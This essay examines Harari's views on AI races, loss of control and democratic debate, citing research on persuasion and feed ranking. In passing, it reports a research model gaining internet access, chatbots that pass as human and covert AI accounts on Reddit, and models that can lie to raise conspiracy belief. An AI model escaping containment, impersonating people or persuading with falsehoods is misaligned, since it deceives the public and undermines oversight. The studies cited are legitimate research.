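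Aza Raskin, who shared the stage with Harari, said that the fear of everyone losing has to become greater than the fear of losing to a rival. A made-up example shows when the risk of a shared loss would give companies reason to slow down. Two companies compete for a prize worth 10. If both go slowly, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 5. A company that races alone is sure to win, unless racing causes a disaster in which both companies lose 10. It can therefore expect more than 5 only if the risk of disaster is below one in four. At a higher risk, each company does better to go slowly, provided the other does too.

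If the other company is racing anyway, though, slowing down gives up the prize without removing the danger (assuming a second racer adds little to the risk). Raskin and Harari are therefore each partly right, since fear can change a company's best choice, but only if the companies can also check on each other.

OpenAI has shown that a leading company can stop on its own. After a research model gained limited internet access, the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, as OpenAI (2026) reports in *Managing frontier AI risk*. But the pause lasted only eleven days and was meant to improve containment, so it is weak evidence about whether anyone would give up a lead of several months. Harari doesn't expect much from voluntary restraint either. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more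 powerful than GPT-4, and later described it as "a PR trick".

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen that November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Public statements like these have some value because each side can hold the other to them. But without specific limits or inspections, neither government has much more reason than before to believe the other is slowing down.

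Harari sees a selfish reason for a dictator to be careful with AI. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he observes that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, while powerful subordinates assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. A ruler who adopts a very capable AI is acquiring another such subordinate. This is one of Harari's more original points, but it may lead a dictator to demand a perfectly obedient AI instead of a weaker one, which would not help the dictator's subjects.

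### Normal technology or loss of control?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of the view of AI that Harris and Harari share. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products. They argue that adoption takes decades in the areas where mistakes are most serious, because organisations and laws change slowly, and that this gives people time to learn how to keep control.

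They also doubt that the careless competitor always wins a race. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, lost its permit to run driverless cars in California in 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. Waymo, a competitor with a better safety record, kept expanding.

The proofs of 2026 do not refute this view, since proving a theorem is very different from running a hospital. Anthropic's incidents count against it because they happened during testing, where slow adoption offered no protection, but they also support it because an ordinary precaution, cutting off the internet, would have prevented them. Harari can also accept that AI is a normal technology, comparable to earlier ones, and still worry. While people were learning to live with industry, they tried building empires, as Belgium did in the Congo, and then fascist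 and communist regimes. He gives humanity a C minus for the twentieth century.

The two sides disagree most about time. According to ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026), a partial translation by a Russian state outlet, Harari told The Economist in August 2026 that AI would take over within ten years if its development kept accelerating. He added that people were still in control and that talk of inevitability was irresponsible, especially from Musk, who runs a large AI company. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) quotes him as saying that humanity might have crossed some critical thresholds by 2028. Yet in London in October, when the journalist Maria Ressa asked how much time was left to act, Harari gave an answer that is easier to defend than these dates, saying that nobody had any idea.

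His explanation of how people would lose control is more useful than the forecast. Few people understand the bond market even now, and Harari expects humans to hand more financial decisions to AI, which handles large amounts of data easily and may invent instruments too complicated for anyone to follow. In a crash, advisers could tell a president what the AI recommended but not why. People would then be like cows, whose lives depend on money they cannot understand.

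The machines in this story don't rebel or need hostile goals, which makes it different from the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, and easier to imagine happening gradually. There are also more chances to stop it, because regulators can forbid a financial product that nobody can explain. But they may hesitate if banks in other countries are making money from it, and finance would then have its own arms race.

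Harari has also discussed these questions with Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division. The two debated for The Economist whether AI could ever have agency. *On the Eve of Abundance*, published in November 2026 by the Microsoft magazine The Humanist Review, is a later conversation between them about whether vastly greater intelligence would help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend. Harari's account of finance suggests that the world would become harder to comprehend.

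When Ressa asked Harari about a pause, he said, according to The Nerve, that people should keep using existing AI systems in medicine and transport but should not race to superintelligence. The two are hard to separate in practice, because the companies that hope to build a superintelligence improve the same general models that doctors and programmers use. A rule against the race would need some measure of how close a model is to superintelligence, and a way for rivals to check each other's results.

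## Bots, ranking algorithms and democratic debate

Harari discussed the state of democratic debate in London on 5 October 2026 with Ressa and Carole Cadwalladr, the investigative journalist who hosted the event. According to The Nerve, he said that people now have the most sophisticated information technology in history but can no longer agree. His argument that AI could make this worse has four steps:

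1. A democracy is a conversation in which citizens exchange views and correct their common mistakes.
2. Ranking algorithms already decide much of what citizens hear.
3. Bots can now join the conversation, win people's trust and change their minds.
4. So citizens may lose the ability to debate and correct errors together.

Harari supports the first step with history. The citizens of Athens could meet in one place, but he knows of no large democracy that existed before newspapers let millions of strangers follow the same arguments. If technology made mass democracy possible, a change in technology could also end it. The economist Joseph Schumpeter used a less demanding definition of democracy, as a competition between leaders for votes. Under this definition, citizens can argue badly and still remove a government they dislike. But they need some accurate idea of what the government has done,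 so false information can damage this kind of democracy too.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Harari's main evidence for the second step is Facebook's role in Myanmar, a mostly Buddhist country where the Rohingya are a Muslim minority. In August 2017 Rohingya militants attacked police posts, and the army responded by burning villages and by raping and killing civilians. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. United Nations investigators later called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate.

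Most people in Myanmar had only recently come online, and for many of them Facebook was the whole internet. Facebook had set its ranking algorithm to increase engagement. In Harari's account, users posted sermons on compassion as well as calls for violence, and the algorithm promoted the calls for violence because outrage kept people on the site. He accepts that human extremists, such as the monk Wirathu, wrote those calls and that soldiers did the killing. He claims only that the algorithm deserves some of the blame, perhaps a very small part. Even that would make this the first ethnic cleansing partly caused by the decisions of a non-human intelligence.

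Investigators mostly blamed people. The UN's fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", but it held the army chiefly responsible and called for its senior generals to be investigated for genocide. It also asked for an independent study of how far Facebook posts had led to violence. That year, The New York Times reported that hundreds of military personnel had secretly run accounts and pages that spread propaganda against the Rohingya. Facebook's own neglect was another cause. According to Reuters, in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for the company could speak Burmese.

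Amnesty International went further in 2022. Using documents leaked by the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen, it concluded that the platform's algorithms had actively amplified the hatred and contributed substantially to the atrocities. According to one document, over 70 per cent of the views of a video by Wirathu came from automatic suggestions shown after people had watched something else.

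That figure is good evidence that the algorithm brought Wirathu viewers who had not looked for him. It doesn't show how many of them came to hate the Rohingya as a result, or whether the army would have behaved differently without it. The army had already driven some 200,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh in 1978, and did so again in the early 1990s, long before Facebook existed. Harari's modest claim is probably true, but we can learn little from this case about healthy democracies. Myanmar's army controlled the police and a quarter of the seats in parliament, so citizens could not have corrected this error even if they had debated it well.

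### What happens when researchers change the feed

Experiments can isolate the effect of ranking much better. In November 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published one in *Science* that did not need a platform's permission. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 American users of X, formerly Twitter, installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. The extension showed some participants fewer of these posts and others more. People who saw fewer felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compare this shift to about three years of ordinary change in how Americans feel about the other party.

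Germain Gauthier and colleagues tested X's algorithm in a study that *Nature* published in 2026. For seven weeks in 2023 they assigned almost 5,000 American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions on some questions, including the war in Ukraine, but did not become more hostile to the other party. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing afterwards. During the 2020 US election, researchers gave some of a group of more than 20,000 Facebook users a chronological feed for three months and found no significant change in polarisation.

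Ranking can change political opinions, but the effects are small and differ between platforms. In these experiments, researchers changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same, so they could not observe how politicians and newspapers change what they write once they learn what the algorithm promotes. This may be the larger effect on a country.

### Can a bot change someone's mind?

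AI is now better than very skilled people at changing minds in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes without knowing which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

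The AI was also better at persuading people to donate money. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Speed explains much of the AI's advantage. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. If truth takes more work to produce than fiction, as Harari says, these results favour persuaders who don't care whether their claims are true.

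But accurate claims can also correct errors. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,190 Americans explain to an AI why they believed a conspiracy theory, and the AI responded to the specific evidence they gave. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) looked for the cause in *Just the Facts*, which reports two experiments with 2,193 people. The AI remained effective when the researchers told participants that it would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or replaced it with a single message. The effect shrank substantially only when they forbade the AI to use facts and arguments.

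The same technique can spread conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had language models argue for or against a theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Whether AI helps citizens correct their errors therefore depends a great deal on the people who train and instruct it.

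Harari expects bots to win people over mainly by befriending them. In *Nexus* he mentions Blake Lemoine, an engineer who lost his job at Google after saying publicly that its chatbot LaMDA had feelings. The experiments suggest that a large supply of facts, or of claims that look like facts, matters more than rapport. But people rarely become close to a stranger in 14 minutes, so these experiments can't rule out what Harari fears.

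Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, come closer to testing it. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point after eight weeks. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't make users sit through a political argument.

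This seems right for an assistant that people use for recipes and homework. It is less reassuring about bots on social media, which can approach people who are already arguing about politics. The effect may also be small because the topic seldom came up, in which case it is weak evidence of how well covert arguments work when it does.

Open persuasion mostly fades as well. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

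As a rough calculation, suppose a campaign gets 5 per cent of voters to talk to its bot. If the bot moves each of them by 12.9 points the day before the vote, average opinion moves by about 0.65 points. If they talked to it months earlier and only 1.9 points remain, the average moves by about 0.1 points. These points measure agreement with a policy, and votes may be harder to change. In an experiment described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a bot that favoured her. Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump bot moved a little over two points towards him.

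Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but it would hardly give it a new kind of power.

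Bots can also damage a debate without persuading anyone. In London, Ressa described organised online attacks in the Philippines that used free speech to pound people into silence, and said that by 2017 women journalists were getting ten times as many of these attacks as men. An experiment on persuasion would not detect this harm, because a reporter who stops publishing has not changed her mind.

### The 2026 midterms

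Some campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 used AI chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that these chatbots can hold thousands of conversations in a day and sometimes try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used them even though he said he was personally rather against AI.

Campaigns also used AI to make video advertisements. Some only used it to replace stock footage, which misleads hardly anyone, but one advertisement showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue the candidate never gave. The fact that these advertisements ran isn't evidence that they changed any votes. A candidate can respond to a faked speech, but it is harder to respond to deception from a thousand accounts that look like ordinary voters.

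Two weeks after the election, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there was no evidence of AI persuading people outside experiments. This point counts against the more extreme predictions, since effects that large would be hard to miss. It is weaker evidence against small effects, because people mistake a successful bot for a person. For example, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts posted more than 1,000 comments over several months, and one of them claimed to be a rape victim. The forum's moderators learned of it only when the researchers told them in 2025.

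### Should bots have to identify themselves?

According to Summify, Harari told Harris that bots should identify themselves, that only humans should have freedom of speech, and that platforms should be responsible for what their algorithms promote but careful about censoring what users write.

Harari compares the first remedy to laws against counterfeit money. He thinks people can't hold a public conversation if anyone can create fake participants, just as they couldn't use banknotes if anyone could print them. He doesn't object to an AI doctor, as long as patients know it is an AI.

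Labels may not make people harder to persuade, however. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), every participant argued with an AI, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests that teaching people about AI may work better than labelling it.

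A better reason to label bots is that citizens judge which views are respectable, and which politicians can win, partly by how many other people seem to agree. Labels keep people from mistaking bots for voters without stopping the bots from making good arguments.

Reserving free speech for humans is complicated because restricting a bot, which has no rights of its own, can still affect the rights of the person who runs it and of its readers. In 1965 the US Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without having to ask the post office for it. American law on chatbots is still unsettled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a case about a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Harari doesn't need to reserve free speech for humans, since a law could let people use AI to write whatever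 they like and forbid them only from presenting the AI as another person.

Anonymous speech makes even this narrower law hard to enforce. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Requiring an "automated" label is compatible with anonymity, because the label needn't reveal who runs the account. But enforcement still depends on finding the bots that are passed off as people. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a human character, picked the AI as the human 73 per cent of the time.

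If people can no longer recognize bots by their writing, platforms may have to ask every user to prove that they are human. South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities from 2007. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million people from one company, and the Constitutional Court struck down the requirement the next year. Cryptographic credentials could let people prove that they are human without giving their names, though people could still sell their credentials to bot operators.

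Some disclosure law already exists. Since 2019 California has forbidden people to use a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell goods or influence a vote. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, is much broader:

- Companies must design AI systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
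- Companies must mark generated text, images, sound and video in a form that other software can detect. EU lawmakers agreed to give systems already on the market a few more months to do this.
- Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake (a realistic fake of a real person, place or event) must disclose it.
- The same users must disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

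This is close to what Harari wants. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The rule should work best on businesses with a reputation and assets in Europe. A foreign intelligence service running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, has little reason to comply.

### Who answers for the algorithm?

Harari told Harris that Lenin and Mussolini had both edited newspapers before they ruled countries, according to Summify. He used these examples to show how much power editors have, and pointed out that social media companies have given that job to algorithms. A newspaper is legally responsible for its front page, but Section 230, a 1996 American law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Harari would leave users free to write, but hold a company responsible when its algorithm recommends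 a false story to millions of people.

American companies can reply that choosing posts is a form of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws restricting how large platforms moderate content. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but its majority said that the First Amendment protects a platform when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. A law telling Facebook which political posts to promote would therefore probably be struck down.

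Yet speakers with constitutional protection can still be held liable, as newspapers are when they lose libel cases. A few weeks after the *Moody* decision, a federal appeals court relied on it in a case about a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a "blackout challenge" after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of it to her. The court reasoned that if recommendations are TikTok's own speech, Section 230 does not protect them. Another appeals court took the opposite view in 2025, in a case about Facebook and the 2015 shooting at a Black church in Charleston.

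The Supreme Court also left open how to treat feeds that respond only to what users click on. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to an AI. If Harari is right that these algorithms decide for themselves, the companies have a weaker claim that the decisions are their speech.

Liability is also hard to apply in practice, because most false or hateful posts are legal and a court would often have nothing to punish. If lawmakers made it illegal to promote falsehoods, a cautious company might stop recommending anything disputed, including accurate reports of a massacre that a government denies. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems pose to elections and public debate, and to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. This approach avoids judging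 single posts and seems more workable, although the experiment on X suggests that switching to a different feed may not undo the old one's effects.

*哈拉瑞倫敦談AI* (林, 2026) reports that Harari also told a London audience to join communities of real people they can trust, and remarked that some people doubt journalists but greatly trust a platform's algorithms. Members of such a community at least know the others are human and can ask them where a claim came from. But neighbours can all be wrong together, as they were during the witch hunts, so they would still need reporters and courts from outside the group.
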